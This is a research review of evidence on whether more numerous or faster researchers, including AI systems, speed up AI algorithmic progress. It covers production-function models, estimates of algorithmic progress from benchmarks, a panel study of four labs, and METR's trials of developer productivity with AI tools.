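# Empirical evidence on whether more or faster researchers speed up AI progress

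## How researchers, their speed and computing power combine to produce AI progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies improve their systems mainly by training models with more computing power, or compute, and by finding better methods and data. Forecasters call the effect of better methods and data algorithmic progress, and measure it by how much the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls each year. If matching last year's best model now takes a third of the compute, algorithmic progress is threefold a year.

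Algorithmic progress depends on research labour and experiment compute. Research labour is the thinking, coding and planning that goes into AI research, whether people or AI systems do it. Experiment compute is the computing power that labs use to test research ideas, rather than for a model's final training or for serving customers. Until recently, labs could only get more research labour by hiring. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. They estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at about today's running costs, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas leading companies now employ thousands.

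A serial speedup means that the same researchers do the same work in less calendar time. Parallel labour means that more researchers, or more AI copies, work at the same time at unchanged speed. Having ten times as many researchers and having researchers who work ten times faster both give a lab ten times the work per day, but the faster researchers finish sooner when each step depends on the one before. Suppose a project consists of twelve experiments, each designed in light of the last, and each needs a day of thought and coding followed by a day of computation. One researcher at normal speed needs 24 days. A researcher ten times as fast needs about 13, because the computations still take 12 days. Ten researchers at normal speed still need 24 days for this project, though they can pursue others alongside it if there is spare compute.

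AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt calls parallel labour (more people working at once) "much less useful" than a serial speedup (the same people working faster) by the same factor. He makes this claim in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April 2026 Redwood Research post about a model from the AI lab Anthropic. The size of the difference has to be measured, and no published study appears to vary headcount and speed separately.

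### Four quantities behind the word "speedup"

A claim that AI makes researchers "four times faster" can mean several things. The table separates four of them and illustrates them with an imaginary lab whose AI tools make coding sixteen times as fast.

| Quantity | What it measures | Imaginary lab |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | How much sooner a given piece of work, such as a bug fix, is finished | 16 times faster coding |
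| Researcher uplift | The factor by which AI tools multiply a researcher's useful output | 4 times |
| Rate of algorithmic progress | How quickly the compute needed for a fixed capability falls | about 2.15 times |
| Overall pace of capability gains | How quickly the lab's models improve from all causes | about 1.75 times |

The factor by which AI tools raise the overall pace of capability gains is the overall research speedup.

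Most of a gain in coding speed does not carry over to a researcher's total output, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, models this for a researcher who spent half the working week on code before AI tools arrived. If research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, faster coding can never more than double output. The gain is larger if extra code can partly replace other work, as a quick prototype may settle a question that would have taken an afternoon of argument. In Kwa's baseline model, the gain in output equals the coding gain raised to the power of coding's share of the time, so a 16-fold coding gain raises this researcher's output 4-fold. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues more generally that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity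 at them and the strength of the remaining bottlenecks.

People also change what they do when a task takes less time. Kwa describes METR colleagues who redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check, which nobody would have done by hand. Doing such a job twenty times faster increases useful output by far less than twentyfold.

Researcher uplift also needs a unit, and Greenblatt proposes two. The serial scale measures how much faster all staff would have to work, at everything including meetings, for the company to give up its AI tools without loss. The parallel scale measures how many times larger the company would have to become, with new staff of similar skill and knowledge. The same tools get a higher number on the parallel scale, because multiplying the number of staff helps less than multiplying everyone's speed by the same factor. A reported uplift of "4x" is therefore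 ambiguous unless the scale is given. The imaginary lab's fourfold uplift is serial.

The figure falls from 4 to 2.15 because experiment compute has not grown along with the labour. It then falls to about 1.75 because faster researchers do not enlarge training runs. Greenblatt guesses that about two thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms and one third from larger training runs, so the overall figure is two thirds of 2.15 plus one third of 1. On these assumptions, a lab needs a serial speedup of roughly 5.3 to double the overall pace, compared with 3.5 to double algorithmic progress alone.

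Specialists also mix up these thresholds. Kwa compares the 3.5 figure with Anthropic's criterion of a doubling in overall progress, but the figure matching that criterion would be 5.3 under Greenblatt's assumptions.

### Labour and experiment compute

For the step from labour to algorithmic progress, the Redwood Research post has a short formula:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

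Labour here means serial speed. Economists call this form a Cobb-Douglas production function, and its exponents are elasticities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an elasticity as the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. One per cent more labour therefore speeds up algorithmic progress by about 0.55 per cent. Elasticities multiply along a chain of causes, and algorithms account for two thirds of all progress, so the same one per cent speeds up overall progress by only about 0.37 per cent.

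The two exponents add up to one, so a lab with ten times the labour and ten times the experiment compute progresses ten times as fast. If only labour increases, it has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, to double the rate of progress.

Greenblatt chose these exponents by judgement rather than measurement. He considers 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute "somewhat plausible", and the reverse as well, and he trusts the formula only for increases below about thirtyfold. He also leaves out the fact that good ideas tend to get harder to find as a field advances, so the formula describes how the pace changes immediately, not over several years.

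Spending data offer an independent check on the labour exponent of 0.55. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a firm buys the cheapest mix of inputs for a given result, each input's share of the budget equals its elasticity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses similar reasoning to set a labour exponent of 0.7 for technological research in general, because labour makes up around 70% of US research and development spending. AI labs buy far more computing power than a typical research department. Cunningham and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which by the same reasoning would put the labour exponent nearer 0.3. Neither figure fits the formula exactly, because one covers the whole economy and the other only the cost of training models, and labs may not choose their mix optimally. The value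 of 0.55 falls between the two figures, but they are too far apart to narrow the range much.

Compute also matters in this comparison because labs keep buying more of it. Kwa estimates that their compute grows about threefold a year, which under Greenblatt's exponents makes progress 1.6 times as fast. To get the same gain from labour alone, a lab would need its staff to work about 2.5 times as fast.

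### The parallelization penalty

So far, labour has referred to researchers' speed. To account for headcount as well, modellers add a parallelization penalty, an exponent λ below 1 that represents the loss from duplication and coordination when a lab adds researchers. Suppose λ is 0.5, a value chosen here for illustration, and applies only to labour. Ten times as many researchers then provide 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times the labour. Applying Greenblatt's exponent reduces the gain further, so the lab progresses about 1.9 times as fast. If researchers instead work ten times as fast, the parallelization penalty doesn't apply, and the lab progresses about 3.5 times as fast.

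The next table repeats the calculation for the three labour exponents that Greenblatt thinks possible, with experiment compute fixed.

| Labour exponent | Progress with ten times the speed | Progress with ten times the headcount (λ = 0.5) | Speed needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 times | 1.4 times | 10 times |
| 0.55 | 3.5 times | 1.9 times | 3.5 times |
| 0.7 | 5.0 times | 2.2 times | 2.7 times |

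In every row, making researchers faster increases progress more than adding researchers does, but how much more depends on λ and the exponent, neither of which anybody has measured well. If λ is 0.5 and the exponent is 0.55, a lab would need more than twelve times its staff to double algorithmic progress by hiring alone.

There are good reasons to expect some penalty for doing research in parallel. Trammell's *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) starts from the fact that a second copy of an idea is worth almost nothing. A factory that doubles all its inputs can make twice as many of the same goods, but two research teams that discover the same algorithm have produced only one algorithm. Teams therefore have to divide the work, share results and put the pieces together. Some experiments also consist of computations that must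 run in sequence, so more chips let researchers run more of these experiments at once but don't shorten any of them.

Trammell argues that even a constant λ overstates the benefit of adding people when headcount becomes very large, because it implies that a lab can reach any speed by adding enough of them. Yet no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. He proposes that the methods for dividing and coordinating work limit speed at any given time, and that better methods raise the limit. AI copies might start with an advantage, since they can share code, logs and context without years of training. But they also tend to have the same biases, so a thousand copies may explore fewer directions than a thousand people would. Trammell describes the parameter as barely studied.

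In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland assume that the penalty for adding employees grows with company size. They use an exponent of 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 employees and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000. With these values, the fivefold and fiftyfold expansions each count as roughly tripling the labour.

Greenblatt and Lifland's thought experiment compares an ordinary future lab with a slow one that has the same total compute but a fiftieth of the working time, a fifth of the staff and no researchers above the median. They guess that the slow lab would progress at no more than about a tenth of the ordinary rate. If so, they argue, a lab with staff fifty times as fast, fifty times as numerous and all world-class should progress at least ten times faster than the ordinary one, unless today's labs happen to be at the point where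 such improvements stop helping much. Chan and colleagues argue more briefly that progress would slow dramatically if researchers were ten times fewer or slower. These arguments offer some support for the idea that more or faster researchers would speed up progress, but losing an input can hurt more than gaining it helps. Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge this with the example of wheat, where a hundredth of the water ruins the crop and a hundred times the water hardly improves it. Their comparison also changes speed, number and quality together, so it cannot show how much each contributes.

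The predicted rate of progress also depends on where λ sits in the equation. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) applies it to labour and compute combined. With λ = 0.5, a lab with ten times as much of both would then progress 3.2 times as fast, compared with 5.3 times if the penalty applied to headcount alone. Penalising the combined total makes sense if parallel experiments duplicate each other as parallel researchers do. But under this approach, making researchers ten times as fast has the same effect as having ten times as many, because both count as ten times the labour.

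### How far labour can replace compute

The Cobb-Douglas form assumes that enough labour can always make up for a shortage of compute, which may be false. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Kwa's examples are left and right shoes, which have a σ of zero because more of one is useless without the other, and butter and margarine, which have a high σ because either will do. Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ equals 1. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input becomes a bottleneck.

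Tom Davidson works out what this could mean for AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He uses a standard formula with a constant elasticity of substitution, here with equal weights on the two inputs:

progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With compute fixed at 1, progress approaches but cannot exceed (½)^(1/ρ), no matter how many researchers there are or how fast they work. A σ of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which limits progress to roughly six times the current pace.

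The ceiling takes effect gradually. At that ρ, ten times the labour gives about 2.4 times the progress, compared with 3.2 times in the equally weighted Cobb-Douglas case. A thousand times the labour gives about 4.9 times the progress, compared with 32 times. The choice of σ therefore matters less for judging today's AI tools than for predicting what millions of AI researchers would do.

The figure of 0.7 comes from a study of labour and capital in US manufacturing, which the research group Epoch AI had brought into the debate. Davidson doubts that it applies to AI research. Such estimates are hard to get right even for factories, and they typically rest on data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas predictions about automated research extrapolate them over several orders of magnitude. These objections make the ceiling less certain, but they don't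 show that it is too low.

His other reasons point towards a higher ceiling:

- Over longer periods, economists find weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms reorganise production around whatever has become plentiful. Fast AI researchers might reorganise a lab in days or weeks.
- Research needs experiments, and compute is only a means to them. More efficient algorithms let a lab run more experiments of a given capability on the same chips.
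- A lab can choose among several routes to better AI, including small experiments, better experimental design and software built around existing models. All of them would have to depend heavily on compute for the ceiling to hold.
- A sixfold limit seems implausibly low to Davidson after conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, such as stopping unpromising runs early or optimising every part of the system.
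- Manufacturing estimates describe more workers, not smarter or faster ones.

The argument about efficient experiments fails if only experiments close in size to the largest models are informative. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms would not help in that case, because they raise the effective compute of the experiments and of the largest models in the same proportion. Davidson replies that the number of these near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade without slowing algorithmic progress. This is evidence against a strict bottleneck, but labour grew over the same years and may have hidden a milder one.

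Factories provide data on hiring more people for the same machines, but none has ever employed people who think ten times faster. Davidson expects smarter and faster researchers to run into compute limits later than a larger number of researchers would. His best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts the ceiling at 32 times the current pace or higher. Data from AI labs do not yet settle the question, since Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ fall on opposite sides of 1.

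## Historical records of algorithmic progress, headcount and compute

AI labs have hired many more researchers and bought far more computing power since 2012, and their methods have improved throughout. With good records of all three, and enough variation in how quickly each grew, economists could estimate how much of the progress came from researchers and how much from computing power.

### Inferring algorithmic progress from benchmark scores

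Nobody can observe algorithmic progress directly. Epoch AI infers it from models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and from estimates of the compute that went into training them. Most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so none of them covers a whole decade. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale. They assume that a score depends on the gap between a model's capability C and a benchmark's difficulty D:

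score = S(α × (C − D))

Here S is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%, and α sets how steep it is for a given benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fit this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which lets them compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method with different units.

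They then split capability into a part due to training compute and a part due to everything else:

C = k × log(training compute) + b

The slope k measures how much capability increases with compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues estimate k by comparing models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. Only three model families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, had enough data, and their average k is 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

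The answer depends heavily on k. The yearly fall is fourfold using the LLaMA 2 family alone and twentyfold using LLaMA 3.1, and the full range is 1 to 50. With the central figures, b accounts for a little over half of the frontier's yearly gain of 0.55 capability units, somewhat less than the two thirds that Greenblatt guesses.

Other estimates differ partly because they track different things.

| Estimate | What it tracks | Yearly fall in compute needed |
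|---|---|---|
| Ho and other co-authors, 2024 | First stage of training (pre-training), 2012 to 2023 | about 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | The most capable models at each date | about 6 times (1 to 50) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | The models with the best algorithms at each date | about 9 times (3 to 40) |
| "Catch-up" estimate, December 2025 | The least compute needed to match a given capability, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 times |

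MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the last estimate. It draws a line through models that reached a given capability level with less training compute than any earlier model. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objects in a comment that the result depends on two or three models. Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 are widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for poor algorithms, so whatever matched them next looks extraordinarily efficient. Shah expects the method to agree with earlier work if these models are left out. The post's author replied that at capability levels these models don't affect, the training compute required still falls by a factor of roughly 16 to 26 per year.

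Even if the higher figure is right, it measures how few resources a developer needs to repeat an existing result. Developers who are catching up can copy methods that researchers at the frontier had to find. The sixfold and ninefold figures are more relevant to this report.

### How much of the gain came from researchers' ideas

In Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter, a researcher who worked on these estimates gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. The researcher also explains why the figure may not measure new ideas at all.

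Selection bias is one reason. The statistical models behind some estimates assume that all labs have equally good methods at any given date. If the labs with the best methods also tend to train the largest models, a regression can misattribute gains from methods to compute, or the reverse. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, has argued that correcting for this could greatly raise or lower the estimates, and the newsletter's author accepts that the true growth rate might be as low as one-ninth of the rate estimated in one of his own papers.

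Better data is another input to algorithmic progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold yearly progress implies that efficiency rose about a millionfold between two models with fairly similar designs. Some of that gain probably came from cleaner text, and some from training on the outputs of stronger models. DistilBERT, an early example of training on a stronger model's outputs, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Labs also spend billions on data, much of it from outside suppliers. A study that explains progress by research staff and compute alone will attribute the effect of this spending to staff or compute.

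The third problem is that some innovations deliver their full benefit only at large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 training operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 operations, the combined gain from the innovations they studied exceeds 20,000-fold, and most of it comes from two changes: the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. The exact figure is unreliable because the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude. But if gains do grow this way, a lab that buys more compute gets more out of old ideas, and its measured algorithmic progress continues for a while even if its researchers discover nothing.

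In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) expects this distortion to be small in the labs' own measurements. He imagines a company that trains one model with 10^25 operations and another the next year with 3 × 10^25. Last year's methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the apparent gain is about 3.3-fold. At last year's scale, the new methods might save a factor of 2.5, which is only somewhat lower. These numbers are invented, and Davidson wants companies to publish the real ones. His argument also applies only to comparisons between successive models. A series that begins in 2012 spans an enormous increase in training compute, so the distortion there could be large.

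### Why steady growth cannot separate staff from compute

Epoch AI's figures for compute are better than any public figures for research staff. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their compute faster than the world total has grown, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Both measures include chips that serve customers, so neither shows how much compute goes to experiments. Similarly, public headcounts usually mix researchers with sales and operations staff.

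Even perfect records would not be enough to separate the effect of research staff from that of experiment compute if both grew at steady rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every year efficiency grows 6-fold, staff 2-fold and compute 3-fold, and that efficiency is proportional to staff^a × compute^b. Infinitely many pairs of exponents satisfy 2^a × 3^b = 6, so the records could not determine a and b.

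| Exponent on staff (a) | Exponent on compute (b) | Yearly gain in the record | Yearly gain if staff grew 4-fold instead | Yearly gain if compute stopped growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 times | 12 times | 2 times |
| 2.58 | 0 | 6 times | 36 times | 6 times |
| 0 | 1.63 | 6 times | 6 times | none |

All three pairs of exponents fit the record perfectly, but they imply very different effects from hiring. They relate the level of efficiency to the level of inputs over many years, so they are not comparable with Greenblatt's 0.55 and 0.45, which describe the immediate effect of inputs on the pace of progress.

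Ten more years of data would not separate the effects of staff and compute if both kept growing as they have. Researchers need periods in which the two grew at clearly different relative rates, such as a hiring freeze during a boom in chip purchases. Without such periods, forecasters have to assume how much each input contributes. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that investment in compute drives algorithmic progress. In their model, slower compute growth therefore slows algorithmic progress too, much as in the last row of the table.

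Research labor and compute may keep rising together. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that when AI tools make a lab's researchers more productive, the lab also has a strong incentive to buy more experiment compute, because its researchers have more ideas to test.

The record before about 2024 also lacks evidence on the effect of faster researchers, because labs hired more people but those people did not think or type noticeably faster than their predecessors. Even if we could perfectly separate the effect of staff from that of compute, we would learn only the effect of adding researchers who work in parallel.

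### Whitfill and Wu's panel of four labs

Whitfill and Wu look for variation in prices instead. They ask how labs changed their mix of staff and compute as one became cheaper relative to the other. If compute becomes cheaper and labs respond by using far more of it per employee, the two are probably good substitutes. If the mix hardly changes, labs probably need both in fixed proportions. Assuming that each lab buys the cheapest mix for the research it wants to do, the relationship is:

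log(experiment compute per employee) = constant + σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute)

Their data consist of 27 yearly observations from OpenAI (2016 to 2024), DeepMind (2014 to 2024), Anthropic (2022 to 2024) and DeepSeek (2023 and 2024). Whitfill and Wu assembled the four quantities as follows:

- Headcount comes from the business database PitchBook and covers all staff. This does no harm if the share of researchers stayed constant.
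- For experiment compute, they add up Epoch's estimates of training compute for each lab's models and take a third of the total. The ratio comes from a single press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.
- Wages come from company accounts for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI up to 2018. For the rest they rely on job advertisements, salary websites and visa records.
- The price of compute is the rental price of the chips that each lab was probably using.

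The baseline version gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. If this estimate is right, labour and compute are strong substitutes, and a shortage of compute would not put a ceiling on research.

The second version counts experiments rather than raw compute. Informative experiments may have to grow with the largest models, so Whitfill and Wu divide experiment compute by training compute to get the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run. The estimate of σ is then −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding labour without adding experiments achieves nothing.

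The two versions give different results because they measure the price of compute differently. In both, labs spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. The baseline version uses the price of a unit of compute, which fell sharply relative to wages. By that measure, labs shifted spending towards the input that was getting cheaper, as buyers do with substitutes. The second version uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose because the largest models grew faster than computing costs fell. By that measure, labs spent a larger share on the input that was getting more expensive, as buyers do with something they cannot go without.

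Whitfill and Wu's robustness checks mostly reproduce the split. When they use only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, the estimates are 2.30 and −0.01. But when they calculate compute prices differently, the baseline estimate drops to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They describe this result as qualitatively similar to the others, though it is below 1 instead of above it and is compatible with the Cobb-Douglas case.

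The second version assumes that experiment compute is a third of training compute for every lab and year, which makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, which helps explain why the equation accounts for 98% of the variation.

A reader of an online version also pointed out that Epoch's list of models implies OpenAI used roughly $30 million of experiment compute over 2023 and 2024, whereas the company spent at least $1 billion on research in 2024 alone. Whitfill replied that the shortfall does not bias σ as long as it is unrelated to relative prices, but agreed that it should make people less certain of the results.

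Another reader doubted that labs were buying the cheapest mix of researchers and compute. He guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output by 50%, while doubling its chips would raise it by only 18%, even though the company spends more on compute than on researchers. By his figures, spending was out of proportion to usefulness by a factor of nine. Whitfill answered that OpenAI's 2024 spending, $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, is more balanced, which would reduce the factor to between three and four. The same reader suspected that the regression's firm effects were misleading. These terms remove permanent differences between labs, such as DeepMind always using more compute per employee than Anthropic, but not changes within a lab, and a lab in 2024 has little in common with the same lab in 2016. Whitfill conceded that bulk discounts on chips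 and the costs of rapid hiring could bias the estimate.

Equity pay causes a similar problem. Where Whitfill and Wu lack company accounts, they use salaries and assume these are a constant 40% of total pay. If equity became a larger part of pay as the labs' valuations rose, wages grew faster than the data show, and the baseline σ of 2.58 is too high.

The study's most important limitation for choosing between more researchers and faster ones is that it treats all labour as alike. Whitfill confirmed this when a reader asked whether faster researchers might replace compute even if more researchers cannot. Labs could hire more people between 2014 and 2024 but could hardly get faster ones, so both estimates of σ are about headcount.

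### A comparison over many orders of magnitude

A commenter on Davidson's 2025 post about compute bottlenecks estimates that, over a longer period, compute for experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude, headcount by three or four, and effective serial labour by about two. If labour has grown so much less than compute, it looks like the scarcer input, and extra labour should be valuable.

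The figure for serial labour is converted from headcount, not measured directly. Three or four orders of magnitude of headcount convert to two of serial labour only if the parallelization penalty λ is between about 0.5 and 0.67. The comparison therefore assumes λ, the quantity that would show how much better faster researchers are than additional ones.

The figures also fit poorly with the formulas. With Greenblatt's exponents, a hundredfold rise in serial labour and a hundred-millionfold rise in experiment compute should have made algorithmic progress about 50,000 times as fast, and the record shows nothing close to that. Good ideas may have become much harder to find, or useful experiments may have grown along with the models, so that most of the added compute went into larger experiments rather than more of them. The increases are also far outside the range in which Greenblatt trusts his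 formula. The comment does count against the view that labs have always had too little compute for their researchers, but it doesn't show how much progress another tenfold increase in labour would bring.

### The acceleration of 2024

The record contains a sudden change of pace, which could reveal more than a steady trend. Ho and colleagues find that frontier capability rose by 0.35 units per year until April 2024 and by 0.69 units per year afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. In simulated data with no acceleration, their method still reported one 38% of the time on average, but other measurements also show that progress sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a 90% acceleration in the ECI and an October 2024 acceleration of 40% in METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take a human.

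The change roughly coincided with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which models learn from whether their attempts succeed. The blogger nostalgebraist, in a November 2026 *Shortform* entry, separates the trend by company and finds that the 2024 break came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show no break until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Nostalgebraist suspects that the same technique reached Anthropic later. Many people credit the later break to AI coding agents, but nobody offers that explanation for the 2024 break, when such agents were still weak.

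One new training method can therefore double the pace of capability gains without a comparable increase in the number or speed of researchers. A larger or faster team might have developed the method sooner, but we can't estimate how much sooner from the timing of a single breakthrough.

Different measures of progress can also speed up at different times. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examine how well OpenAI's models predict held-out code before reinforcement learning begins. Prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Scores on capability tests have not accelerated as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

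Anthropic's data show the reverse pattern. Three successive versions of its Claude Sonnet model had almost the same prediction error after pre-training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published these figures on 4 December 2026. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov notes that this applies only to "most" of the models, so the largest may have used more.

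Kaplan's statement is about the compute used in final training runs, not in experiments. A lab can use a lot of compute on experiments that make a model more efficient, then train that model with a modest amount. Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

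## Trials and surveys of people working with AI tools

The historical evidence is mostly about the number of researchers, but AI coding tools have made it possible to study their speed as well. METR has run randomized trials and a large survey, and Anthropic has surveyed its own staff.

### METR's 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. The trial had four steps:

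1. Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bug fixes and new features, and split up any that would take more than two hours.
2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. If so, they could choose any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
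4. The developer did the task, usually while recording the screen, made any changes that a reviewer asked for, and reported the total time.

Developers in METR's trial chose their tasks before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI, so AI could not change what counted as a task. Earlier field studies counted lines of code or completed code changes and found increases of 14% to 51%, but such counts also rise when AI writes wordier code or people split a job into smaller pieces. When the developers in METR's trial could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour of work but still took longer to finish.

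Becker and colleagues measure the effect as a change in average completion time:

effect = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

This trial comes close to measuring serial speedup, since it compares how long the same people take to do similar work. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval +2% to +39%), based on 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The estimate adjusts for forecast difficulty because the randomly assigned AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder. Without the adjustment, the figure would be 34%.

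The developers did not notice the slowdown. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists predicting a saving of 39% and 54 machine learning specialists predicting 38%. Although the developers misjudged the effect of AI, they were reasonably good at judging how long one task would take relative to another, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

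Becker and colleagues looked at 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI's usefulness.
- They already knew their code very well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best.
- The projects were large, complex and on average ten years old.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.
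- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project works.

The screen recordings are consistent with this explanation. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, reviewing output, waiting and doing nothing visible. Becker and colleagues found evidence against six other explanations, including outdated models and cheating, but could not tell whether the remaining nine played a role. With only 16 developers, they could not test any single explanation rigorously.

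The slowdown was measured with AI tools from February to June 2025, which are many model generations old. Even then, Becker and colleagues thought that AI might speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models might soon help in their own setting. The gap between the developers' estimated and measured speed is more relevant to current evidence, because much of that evidence consists of people's own estimates. The developers estimated that AI saved them 20% of their time, which would mean working 1.25 times as fast as normal. They actually worked at 0.84 times their normal speed, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

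### The follow-up trial

METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR (2026) published the results in February, along with its reasons for distrusting them.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
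| From August 2025 | 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025 | 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

An 18% time saving means working about 1.2 times as fast. Both newer intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect. METR still thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the trial lost many of the people and tasks that AI would have helped most.

More developers than before refused to take part, because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Others never finished tasks that had been randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to put up with working without AI.

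The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to judge how much the missing tasks and developers matter. In the published data, AI saved 6% of the time overall, 12% on tasks where the developer had expected to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. If half of the relevant tasks and developers are missing and resemble the high end of those observed, the overall saving would be about 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour a large effect, but they may still be too cautious, because cutting a job from twenty hours to two saves 90% of the time, far more than any saving in this reanalysis.

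Higher pay might have kept more of these people and tasks in the trial, but it would not have made time easier to measure. By late 2025 many developers were using agents, AI systems that work through a task on their own, and doing other things while the agents ran. Some told METR they could no longer say how long a task had taken.

Suppose a task takes two hours by hand. An agent also needs two hours, but the developer spends only half an hour on instructions and review. The developer can then supervise four agents and finish four tasks in two hours. A trial that measures elapsed time per task would show no gain, while one that measures the developer's working time per task would show a fourfold gain. That gain requires tasks that can run in parallel. If each task depended on the result of the previous one, the developer would finish the series no sooner than by hand.

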